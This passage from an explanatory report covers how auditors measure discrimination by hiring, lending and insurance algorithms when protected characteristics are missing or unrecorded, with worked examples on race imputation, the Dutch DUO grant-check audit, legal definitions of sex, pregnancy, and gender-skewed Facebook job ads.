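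This is a fair criticism of the categories, but it supports collecting more detailed data, since an agency with no data cannot compare Koreans with Indians either. The third point is stronger. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, told NPR that some companies had paid managers bonuses for meeting diversity targets, and argued that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know its employees' race and sex. Article 4a reduces the risk of misuse by limiting who sees the data and what they may do with them. The EEOC could have set similar limits instead of choosing between the old reports and no reports.

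Lucas also says that the EEOC can still demand demographic data when it investigates a particular employer. This helps only if someone complains and the employer has kept records. An applicant rejected by software may never suspect that it treats her group worse. The July proposal also covered the duty to keep the records needed for the reports, and an employer that has never recorded race cannot provide that data.

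Employers will still collect some data on workers' race and sex. Claims Journal's *Agency Ends Requirement for Employers to Report Data on Worker Race, Sex* (2026) reports that the vote does not affect the separate reporting rules in California, Illinois and Massachusetts. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, told the EEOC that many companies plan to keep collecting the information to help them comply with discrimination law.

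### American lenders

Lenders have long faced tighter restrictions than employers. Regulation B, the main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The ban makes it harder for loan officers to discriminate, but it also leaves lenders that use scoring models with no direct way to compare approval rates between groups.

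Mortgages are the main exception, because federal law requires most mortgage lenders to ask for applicants' ethnicity, race and sex and to report the answers. If someone who applies in person declines to answer, the lender must record what it can from the person's appearance or surname. A bank may therefore be able to use its own records to compare approvals by race for mortgages but not for credit cards.

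Regulation B also lets a lender ask these questions as part of a self-test of its compliance with the Act, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. A lender can therefore lawfully collect the data to audit its credit card model, but it has to set up the test and persuade people to take part.

### Why people do not answer

People may decline to answer even when asking is allowed. The disabled man who supported abolishing Form CC-305 told the Labor Department that he and many other employees whose disabilities are not obvious often chose not to disclose them. He considered the data unreliable because some feared stigma and others did not believe that answering would change anything. The EEOC's July proposal cites a law review article that gives similar reasons for objecting to questions about race: people may expect discrimination or think the matter private.

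Asking applicants about their protected characteristics after the hiring decision would reduce their fear of discrimination, but those rejected would have little reason to reply. An employer could instead ask at the start and keep the answers from the people and software making the decision, but applicants would have to trust it to do so.

The EEOC once told employers to judge employees' race by looking at them. This gave employers a label for every employee, but some of the labels were bound to be wrong. In 2005 the EEOC made asking employees the preferred method, which gives them control over how an employer classifies them but also lets them decline to answer.

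Missing answers always make an audit less precise. They also bias it if the people who answer fare differently from those in the same group who do not. Suppose 800 applicants without a disability and 200 disabled applicants apply for a job. A screener selects 240 of the 800, or 30%. Half of the disabled applicants have a gap in their CVs because of illness, and it selects 10 of those 100. It selects 30 of the 100 disabled applicants without a gap. The true impact ratio for disabled applicants is 0.67. If all the applicants without a disability answer the question, the ratio the auditor calculates depends on which disabled applicants do:

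| Disabled applicants who disclose | Selected | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.67 |
| 50 with a gap, 50 without | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |
| 20 with a gap, 80 without | 26 | 26% | 0.87 |
| 80 with a gap, 20 without | 14 | 14% | 0.47 |

The same number of people disclose in the last three rows, so the response rate alone does not show whether the ratio is accurate. In the third row, the people most likely to be rejected are the least willing to disclose, and the screener passes the four-fifths rule. In the fourth, they are the most willing, perhaps because they want to explain their gaps, and the audit exaggerates the disadvantage.

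The employer knows whom it selected even when it does not know who is disabled, so the auditor can compare selection rates between people who declined to answer and people who answered. In the third row, the screener selected 14% of those who declined and about 30% of those who answered. This difference suggests that the ratio of 0.87 may be wrong, though it does not show why people declined. If the same 100 people had answered "no" instead, the auditor would have counted them as not disabled, the ratio would have risen to 0.92, and there would have been no missing answers to check.

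## Estimating disparities when the characteristic is not recorded

An auditor who has a system's decisions but no record of people's groups can try to estimate the missing characteristic from other data, which researchers call imputation. The best-studied case is race in the United States, where lenders generally are not allowed to ask about it except for mortgages. Most states also do not record race when people register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026). But lenders and election officials have names and addresses, which carry information about race.

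The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers first developed to study racial gaps in health care. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes its best-known use, by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, in a case against Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement over car loans to minority borrowers. Republican staff on a congressional committee later dismissed the bureau's work on car loans as "junk science". The phrase is unfair to BISG, which often predicts race correctly, but even a method that is right about most people can badly misestimate the gap between groups.

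### From a surname and an address to a probability

BISG uses two sets of census figures. The first is the racial make-up of the people with each surname. The second is the share of each racial group's population that lives in a particular area, such as a ZIP code or a census block. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ S

The vertical bar means "given". S is the sum of the same product over all racial groups, so that each person's probabilities add up to 1.

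Suppose a lender wants to estimate a credit card customer's race. In this invented example, 60% of people with her surname are white and 35% are Black, and her area is home to one in every 100,000 white Americans and six in every 100,000 Black Americans.

| Group | Share of people with her surname | Share of the group living in her area | Product (× 100,000) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.60 | 21% |
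| Black | 0.35 | 6 in 100,000 | 2.10 | 75% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.10 | 4% |

Her surname alone suggests that she is white, but her address outweighs it. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a paper on LinkedIn's members, gives a real case in which someone called Diaz in ZIP code 90403, in Santa Monica, California, has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white, with the rest spread over four other groups. A later version of the method, BIFSG, also multiplies by the share of each group that has the person's first name.

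A smaller area usually gives a better estimate. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022), which compares BISG with machine learning, reports that census blocks work best, but that ZIP codes provide most of the improvement in accuracy.

The formula treats surname and address as unrelated among people of the same race, but they are often related. Relatives with the same surname may live near each other, and the category "Asian or Pacific Islander" includes Vietnamese and Indian families, who have different surnames and often live in different places. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) reduces the problem by using voter lists to count how often each surname occurs in each area, then adjusting the estimates to fit those counts.

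*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) points out that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames. Census data also describe everyone who lives in an area, while the auditor needs to know about the people who applied.

### Random errors hide a gap

The simplest way to use these probabilities is to give everyone the label of their likeliest group and then calculate impact ratios as usual. Some of the labels will be wrong. Suppose a screener selects 30% of group A and 22% of group B, the groups are the same size, and 20% of the people in each group get the other group's label at random:

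1. Of the people with the label A, 80% belong to A and 20% to B. The screener selects 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 22% = 28.4% of them.
2. Of the people with the label B, 80% belong to B and 20% to A. The screener selects 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 30% = 23.6% of them.
3. The impact ratio is 23.6/28.4, or 0.83, instead of the true 0.73.

The screener fails the four-fifths rule, but the auditor concludes that it passes. Testing more applicants would not help, because the labels would be wrong just as often and the auditor would only measure the wrong ratio more precisely.

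These errors distort the estimate more when one group is small. If B makes up only 10% of applicants and the error rate is still 20%, about 69% of the people labeled B belong to A. The estimated ratio rises to 0.92, and the estimated gap almost disappears.

### Systematic errors can exaggerate it

In practice, errors in the labels are not random. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a hypothetical example of a rich neighbourhood and a poor one, each with 100 loan applicants. In the rich neighbourhood, 70 applicants belong to the advantaged group A and 30 to group B. In the poor one, the numbers are reversed. A lender approves everyone from the rich neighbourhood and nobody from the poor one, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

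An auditor who knows only the addresses labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B, and finds a gap of 100 points. The errors exaggerate the gap because they depend on the outcome. The 30 members of B whom the auditor mistakes for members of A are the only members of B who got loans.

Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities. An applicant from the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. This gives the correct approval rates of 70% and 30%.

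Weighting works here because the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their race. The next table adds two lenders that don't treat neighbours alike. The second lender, also from Chen and colleagues, approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. The third swaps the two groups' rates, approving 80% of A and 70% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of A and 20% of B in the poor one.

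| Lender | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B among neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favours A among neighbours | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The third row is the most worrying for an audit. Weighting divides the approvals in each neighbourhood between A and B as though the lender had treated neighbours equally, so it hides part of any discrimination between them. Chen and colleagues prove that the error in a group's rate depends on the covariance, within each area, between belonging to the group and being approved. For the third lender, this covariance is 0.021 for group A. Dividing it by A's share of all applicants (half) shows that weighting puts A's approval rate 4.2 percentage points too low. By the same reasoning, it puts B's rate 4.2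 points too high.

The true gap can lie outside the range between the two estimates. In the second row, it is 10 points, which is smaller than either estimate, so an auditor cannot safely report the two as its lower and upper limits.

Chen and colleagues also tried both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include the race applicants reported. The public records omit names, so the researchers estimated race from addresses alone. Labelling people by group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them.

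The overstatement also depended on how confident the auditor had to be before assigning a label. It tended to be larger with a threshold of 90%, which left 63% of applicants without a label, than with a threshold of 50%, which left 6.5% without one. The lower threshold did better in these data because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, which may not happen in other data.

### What names and addresses cannot settle

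Kallus and colleagues show that the available data limit what an auditor can estimate, whatever the method. The auditor has one dataset with decisions, names and addresses, and another with race, names and addresses. Because neither dataset records both race and decisions, many different gaps in decisions between racial groups may be consistent with both.

The third lender approves 77 of the 100 applicants from the rich neighbourhood. Only 70 of the 100 belong to A, so at least 7 of the successful applicants must belong to B, and at most 30 can. In the poor neighbourhood it approves 23 people, any number of whom could belong to B. The total for B is therefore between 7 and 53, and A accounts for the rest of the 100 approvals. The gap could be anything from 86 points in A's favour to 6 points in B's, so an auditor with only these figures could not tell which group did worse.

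Better proxies narrow the range. If A made up 95% of the applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 5% in the poor one, and the lender approved the same numbers of people, the gap would be between 44 and 64 points in A's favour. The auditor could then be sure that B did worse. Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for mortgage decisions and for doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Even a wide range is useful, because it shows that any single figure would depend on an assumption that the auditor cannot confirm from the data.

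*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) makes one such assumption, that surname has no bearing on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. Researchers can then use differences in outcomes between surnames to estimate differences between races. The assumption is plausible for a credit formula that never receives a name, but much less so for a language model that reads whole CVs, because the model might give a Black applicant called Washington a lower score than an equally qualified Black applicant called Miller.

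### A test with car insurance premiums

Many audits use regression to estimate the gap between groups after allowing for other differences, such as age. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested what happens when the regression uses inferred race. Insurers may soon have to run such regressions, since Colorado's draft testing rules contemplate the use of inferred race.

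The researchers used North Carolina's voter register, which includes the race that voters report. They took 1.85 million voters from 100 ZIP codes and assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a person of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code. All the premiums were for a driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then used BIFSG to guess each voter's race, choosing the most likely group.

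The guesses matched the reported race for 81% of voters, but accuracy varied between groups. About 65% of Black voters were labeled "Black" and 32% were labeled "white". The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters, before any adjustment.

| Group | Reported race | Guessed race, effect of mixing alone | Guessed race, actual premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
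| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's reported race, then compared the guessed groups. This isolates the effect of putting people in the wrong group. White voters paid the least and were the largest group, so those wrongly placed in other groups pulled those groups' averages down. Every gap shrank, as in the example with random errors.

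The last column uses the actual premiums, and the estimated gap for Black voters is 29% too large. BIFSG tends to assign people to the largest group in their area, so it was more likely to identify Black voters correctly in heavily Black ZIP codes, where premiums also tended to be higher. It more often misclassified Black voters as white in mostly white areas, where premiums were lower.

Even after adjusting for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). For Asian and Hispanic voters, the two methods gave nearly the same gap.

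These errors may be larger or smaller in other systems. The premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and gender, so neighbours of the same age and gender had the same premium whatever their race. A lender or a CV screener judges individuals and could treat such neighbours differently. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies in which guessed race overstated disparities, and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them. An auditor who has only guesses usually cannot know whether they overstate or understate the disparity.

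### Volunteers and third parties

The auditor can avoid guessing by asking a sample of people to state their race. Even a small sample can be used to check an imputation method, because the auditor can calculate the gap among the volunteers twice, once from their answers and once from the guesses, and see whether the guesses make the gap larger or smaller.

Measuring the gap from the answers alone requires more people. With selection rates of 30% and 22%, the auditor would need about 230 volunteers from each group for the difference to be statistically significant. As with disability, the people who answer may also differ from those who do not. Wang, Yin and colleagues note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) that some people withhold their gender when they apply for jobs in fields dominated by the opposite sex.

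A trusted third party may persuade more people to answer. Xin and colleagues point to work by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which in 2023 discussed organisations that would hold demographic data on behalf of others. For a CV screener, the arrangement could work as follows:

1. Applicants give their ethnicity to the third party, under a code number.
2. The employer sends the third party the same code numbers with the screener's decisions.
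3. The third party matches the two files and calculates the impact ratios.
4. The employer receives only the ratios and the size of each group.

The employer never learns any applicant's ethnicity, so it cannot use the answers to reject someone. But the third party would have to withhold results for very small groups. If only one Bangladeshi person applied and the report gave a selection rate of zero for Bangladeshi applicants, the employer might work out who that person was. People could still decline to answer, so the sample could remain unrepresentative.

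A national statistics office can sometimes solve this last problem, because it already holds the characteristic for almost everyone. The Dutch government used its statistics office this way to test a fraud detection system.

### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. Between 2012 and 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used an algorithm to find students who might be claiming it while still living at home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm as a simple set of rules that gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180 based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Younger students, vocational students and students who lived close to their parents got higher scores. DUO's staff then went through lists of students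 and chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit.

The first evidence of bias came from journalists. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports that they approached 70 lawyers, 32 of whom supplied information about 376 court cases. The student had a migrant background in 367 of these cases. But the figure covered only students who had gone to court with those lawyers, and DUO did not record its students' origins.

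Consultants from PwC then compared DUO's checks with migration figures for postcodes. They could not be fully certain that DUO had treated like cases alike. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, although it still had no direct figures on students' origins.

Statistics Netherlands supplied those figures two months later. According to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, DUO sent the office students' citizen service numbers along with their education, age, distance from their parents, risk category and the results of any checks. Statistics Netherlands linked these records to its own data on where the students and their parents were born. It gave the auditors only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten.

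Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the resulting report, follows everyone who was receiving the grant on 1 February 2014. It classifies a student as having a non-European background if the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

| Group of students, 2014 | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| All 248,650 grant recipients | 22.0% |
| Students with a high or very high risk score | 36.0% |
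| 2,810 students whom staff selected for a check | 63.2% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high risk score, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. DUO selected about 3.2% of students with a non-European background and 0.5% of students of Dutch origin. Students with a non-European background were also three times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse. These figures cover the whole population of recipients, so they have no sampling error.

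The totals also show why the algorithm was biased. At the lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at universities. Students living near their parents were also more likely to have a non-European background. The algorithm gave older students lower scores, and students with a non-European background were older on average, but this only partly offset the effect of the other two rules.

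But selection by staff contributed more to the disparity than the algorithm did, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed the larger part of the problem. Among students with high scores, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Among students with low scores, they were 1.8 times as likely. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced. The cause may have been the staff's instructions, which ruled out visits to student houses and treated living with relatives as a reason for a visit.

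A single ratio can easily mislead, as the figures for 2019 show. In that year, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely to get a high risk score. But the algorithm could not score students whose parents' address was unknown, including many refugees and other recent migrants. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European migrants were still overrepresented among the high scores, and staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select students with a non-European background for a check.

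Linkage appears to have uncovered more bias than earlier methods did. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that previous work relied on surnames and assessments, and that the education minister said the new data suggested the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought". In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, and the following month the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

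The method required the auditors to decide in advance which totals to request, and they asked for 1,401 across different years. They could not examine individual students to find out why staff had selected them. They also could not establish whether misuse was more common in one group, because DUO had checked the groups at very different rates and its random samples were too small.

Holstege and colleagues used the same case to test an alternative that needs no data on origin. Their software sorts people into clusters and looks for clusters that the algorithm treats differently. It found three such clusters among the 214,599 students with a known risk score in 2014. The algorithm had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of the students in these clusters, respectively, as high risk. Based on totals from Statistics Netherlands, an estimated 10%, 17% and 41% had a non-European background.

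The match is encouraging, but the software could not have identified the protected group by itself. An auditor using it would have learned that the algorithm gave high scores to vocational students who lived near their parents, which anyone could have learned by reading the algorithm's three rules. Clustering may be more useful for a complex model whose rules nobody can read, though someone would still have to find out who was in each cluster.

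In 2026 a state commission on discrimination recommended that the Dutch government stop using this kind of profiling and check either a random selection of people or everyone, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. DUO is building a new system instead, and the education minister says independent reviewers will examine it before it is used.

### Sex, region and health

Methods developed for race work well for some other characteristics and badly for others. First names predict sex fairly well because most belong overwhelmingly to women or to men. The estimated probability that a person is a woman is therefore usually close to 0 or 1, which keeps the range of possible disparities narrow. The exceptions depend partly on the country. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

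Names only sometimes indicate regional origin. Some surnames are concentrated in one part of a country, but others are common everywhere, and families move. An address shows where an applicant lives now, which may be far from where they grew up. Linking applicants to a statistics office's data is more promising, because an office that records people's country of birth may also record their town of birth.

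An auditor can infer almost nothing about health from names and addresses. Suppose half of a company's applicants live in areas where 15% of people are disabled, and half in areas where 25% are. In both kinds of area, the company's screener selects 30% of applicants without a disability and 20% of disabled applicants, so the true impact ratio is 0.67. An auditor who assigns each person to the likeliest group will label everyone "not disabled" and have no disabled group to compare. If the auditor instead weights applicants by their probability of being in each group, the estimated selection rates are 28.0% for applicants without a disability and 27.9% for disabled applicants. The resulting ratio of 0.99 would make the screener appear almost perfectly fair.

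Estimating a person's protected characteristic may do harm even when the estimate is accurate. If a woman chose not to state her ethnicity, an auditor who estimates it overrides that choice. A file of estimates could also help someone discriminate against the people in it, whether or not the estimates are correct. In the EU, the estimates may themselves count as special category data.

The auditor can reduce the risk of misuse by calculating the weighted rates and then deleting the individual probabilities. Deleting them doesn't help the woman who did not want anyone to estimate her ethnicity, though the intrusion is fairly small if the auditor uses only her name, her address and public census tables. But to guess accurately who has depression or cancer, an auditor would need information such as purchases, internet searches or sick leave, and collecting it would seriously invade people's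 privacy even if the screener turned out to be fair.

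## Sex

Sex is harder to test than it looks, because an auditor could mean four different things by it: sex at birth; the sex in an official record, such as a passport; the gender a person identifies with, called gender identity; or the sex that a recruiter or a computer infers from a name, voice or face. It looks like the easiest protected characteristic to test because most job application forms ask for the applicant's sex, and a first name usually suggests it when they do not.

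For most people all four agree. But if a transgender woman and a non-binary person whose sex at birth was female apply for the same job, the group each is counted in depends on the auditor's definition.

| Definition | Sarah | Alex |
|---|---|---|
| Sex at birth | Man | Woman |
| Official record | Depends on whether she has changed it | Usually woman |
| Gender identity | Woman | Neither |
| Inferred from first name | Woman | Unclear |

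Software that infers sex from photographs introduces additional errors. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs in 2018, the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. An auditor who relied on the worst program would count many darker-skinned women as men.

### Which definition the law uses

In 2025 the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether sex in the Equality Act means sex at birth or sex as legally recorded. Scotland had set targets for the number of women on public boards, and its ministers counted a transgender woman towards them if she had a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal gender. For Women Scotland, a feminist organisation, argued that "woman" in the Act means a biological woman. All five judges agreed, according to the court's *Press Summary of For Women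 Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025).

Several of the court's reasons concern how to group people. The Act's rules on pregnancy work only if "woman" has a biological meaning. Employers also need to know who is in each group, but they could not ask who has a certificate because that information is private. In the full judgment, *For Women Scotland Ltd (Appellant) v The Scottish Ministers (Respondent)*, the court adds that grouping people by certificate would distort public bodies' data on inequality. The privacy argument is the strongest of these for an auditor. The distortion would be slight, since the court accepts that certificate holders may be too few to matter statistically.

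The ruling still allows claims for discrimination by perception. In the court's example, a transgender woman can claim sex discrimination if a manager gives a job to a man instead of her because the manager thinks she is a biological woman. A British auditor therefore needs two definitions of sex. A transgender woman named Sarah counts as a man when the auditor compares men's and women's selection rates, but as a woman in a paired test that changes first names.

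Sarah can also claim under gender reassignment, a separate characteristic in the Act. Alex's position is less certain. In 2020 an employment tribunal accepted that gender reassignment covered a gender-fluid engineer at Jaguar Land Rover, but employment tribunal decisions do not bind other tribunals.

In January 2025, US President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, published in the Federal Register as *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism* (2025). The order recognises two sexes and defines sex as an "immutable biological classification", according to *Executive Order on Women and Gender* (2025), a notice from AILA, an association of immigration lawyers. It also requires federal departments to make passports and visas match this definition. Americans could previously choose the sex marker on their passports, so an auditor who copied sex from passports might count a trans woman as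 a woman if her passport dates from 2024 and as a man if it dates from 2026.

The order directs federal agencies but does not change Title VII. Under *Bostock*, Title VII protects transgender workers as well as gay ones. The Supreme Court decided that case while assuming that "sex" means biological sex, so Sarah has a claim even under the order's definition if an employer fires her for living as a woman. She may have to bring it herself, because in early 2025 the EEOC asked courts to dismiss several cases it had brought for transgender workers.

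After *Bostock*, an audit that compares men with women covers only part of what Title VII counts as sex discrimination. A screening tool could give lower scores to all applicants who mention an LGBT society and still select men and women at the same rate.

### What the definition changes in an audit

Few people change groups when an auditor classifies them by gender identity instead of sex at birth, so the impact ratio for women usually stays about the same. The larger problem is that neither classification alone will detect discrimination against transgender people. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for jobs, and 30 in each group are transgender. A screener selects 30% of the other applicants but only five of the transgender applicants in each group. Men and women both have a selection rate of 29.9% under either classification.

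The problem appears when the auditor compares transgender applicants with everyone else. The screener selects 17% of the transgender applicants, an impact ratio of 0.56 with a z-score of about 2.2. For this comparison, the auditor needs to know each applicant's sex at birth and gender identity, and some transgender applicants will not want to give an employer both.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) describes a paired test of seven language models, all from around 2023. The researchers put 25 gender-neutral names on real CVs and added "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them" after each name. The models generally rated candidates with "they/them" as the most qualified, but were not consistently more or less likely to hire them. Three models tended to offer them more pay than men, and two offered them less. The researchers suggest that the models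 may not have fully understood the pronouns, in which case the results are weak evidence of how newer models treat non-binary people.

### Pregnancy

A data column that records only "male" or "female" does not show whether someone is pregnant, although the law ties pregnancy closely to sex. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, even though every applicant was a woman.

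In 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled that General Electric could exclude pregnancy from its disability benefits without discriminating by sex, because the people who were not pregnant included women as well as men. Congress rejected this reasoning in 1978 by adding pregnancy to Title VII's definition of sex. An auditor who compares only men with women repeats the court's mistake, because combined results for all women can hide how a system treats those who are pregnant.

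Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the CVs of 50 of the women mention recent maternity leave. A screener rejects all 50 and selects 30% of everyone else. The women's selection rate is 27%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. The gap is also small enough to be due to chance, with a z-score of about 1.1. The screener passes both checks despite rejecting every woman whose CV mentions maternity leave. An auditor would find the problem by comparing those 50 women with the other 450.

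In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), the company had refused to consider women with pre-school children for a job but hired men who had them. At least 75% of the people it hired for the job were women, so an audit that compared only men with women would have found nothing wrong. The Supreme Court held that an employer could not have one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers.

Employment records can identify some mothers. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), which models people's careers from administrative data, counts a woman as a mother if she took at least two months of maternity leave in a year. This rule misses women who are currently pregnant and women who were not entitled to maternity leave. An auditor who applied it to job applicants would also miss women whose records and CVs don't mention the leave.

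A paired test can use the same woman's CV with and without a line about maternity leave. Since pregnancy discrimination needs no male comparator, the tester doesn't have to invent an equivalent for a man. Research on human bias suggests that motherhood is worth testing. *The Effect of Increased Access to IVF on Women's Careers* (2022) summarises an experiment by Shelley Correll and colleagues in which participants and real employers viewed mothers less favourably than women without children who had the same CV. Fathers were not viewed less favourably for having children. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, cites evidence that human bias against women grows when they have children.

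A language model could favour women's names and still penalise mothers, which a test that changed only names would miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models in one prompt that discrimination based on pregnancy is illegal, but did not test how the models treated pregnancy.

The definition of sex also affects testing for pregnancy discrimination. Britain's equality regulator told the government in 2023 that if a gender recognition certificate determined sex under the Equality Act, the Act's pregnancy protections would not cover a pregnant transgender man who had one. The Supreme Court's biological definition does cover him, but he may tick "man" on a form, and an auditor who looks for pregnancy only among people who ticked "woman" would then miss him.

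### Proxies for sex

Several details in a CV can tell a screener an applicant's sex:

- **First names** are usually the clearest sign, and they work in many languages. In Japanese, the last sound and last written character of a name together are a very strong guide to sex.
- **Pronouns** such as "she/her" state a gender identity, which may differ from sex at birth.
- **Career breaks and part-time work** are more common among women, largely because of childcare, but many men have them and many women do not.
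- **Single-sex schools and clubs** can identify sex almost with certainty. Karvonen and Marks used Morehouse College as a sign that an applicant was Black, but Morehouse is also a men's college, so the same line suggested sex.
- **Wording** can differ between men's and women's CVs even when their jobs are the same.

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", and favoured verbs such as "executed" that were more common on men's CVs. Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and later abandoned it.

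Career breaks are harder to judge. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten language models how far they agreed that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as those without one, then reversed the claim. Overall, all ten leaned towards the candidates with gaps. But a model that expresses this opinion might still score a CV with a gap lower, so an employer would need to test the model's decisions as well. The test also gave no reason for the gaps.

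### What a ban on using sex achieves

The EU's ban on sex-based insurance prices shows how proxies can undermine a rule that forbids only the use of the characteristic itself. After the *Test-Achats* ruling, insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums from December 2012. Suppose a car insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers, and claims cost it an average of €600 a year for a man and €400 for a woman. Ignoring other costs, it charges those amounts before the ban. After the ban, if it knows nothing else about its customers, it must charge everyone €500.

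Now suppose half the customers are builders, 80% of them men, and half are nurses, 80% of them women. Claims still depend only on sex. The insurer finds that builders cost €560 on average and nurses €440, and sets its prices accordingly:

| Customer | Premium before the ban | Premium based on occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Male builder | €600 | €560 |
| Female builder | €400 | €560 |
| Male nurse | €600 | €440 |
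| Female nurse | €400 | €440 |

Men now pay €536 on average and women €464, so the gap has fallen from €200 to €72. But a woman who works as a builder pays €160 more than before, although she drives no differently. With enough proxies, the insurer could guess almost everyone's sex, and its prices would return almost to €600 for men and €400 for women.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling try to prevent this by letting insurers use a factor that correlates with sex only if it affects the risk in its own right. Engine size can qualify, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. Occupation would not qualify in this example, because it predicts claims only through sex. If the insurer measured speeding instead, men might still pay more on average, but a careful man would no longer pay more because other men speed. The ban can therefore improve pricing, even if it doesn't fully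 close the gap between men's and women's premiums, but only if someone checks why each factor predicts claims.

### Facebook's job advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, does not let employers target job advertisements by gender, but its algorithm still decides which users see them. To test the algorithm, the campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook advertisements for real jobs, specifying only that they be shown to adults who lived in a particular country or had recently been there. According to the group's *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), Facebook then showed them to the users it predicted were most likely to click.

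The results followed gender stereotypes. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw an advertisement for a receptionist were women and 96% of those who saw one for a mechanic were men, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that announced the Dutch complaint. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that in France, women made up 93% of the audience for preschool teacher ads and 6% of the audience for mechanic ads. Across all six countries in the test, which included India and South Africa, men made up an average of 90.9% of the audience for mechanic ads and women an average of 78.6% of the audience for preschool teacher ads, according to the news site Ekklesia.

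These percentages show the share of men and women among the people who saw each advertisement. Calculating how likely a man or a woman was to see it also requires knowing how many men and women use Facebook, but the gaps are so large that this makes little difference. If equal numbers of French men and women used Facebook, a man was about 16 times as likely as a woman to see the advertisement for the mechanic's job. If only 40% of users were women, he was still about ten times as likely.

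Competition between advertisers cannot explain the whole pattern either. Other companies may pay more to reach women, and job advertisements would then reach mostly men, but Facebook showed the advertisements for preschool jobs mostly to women.

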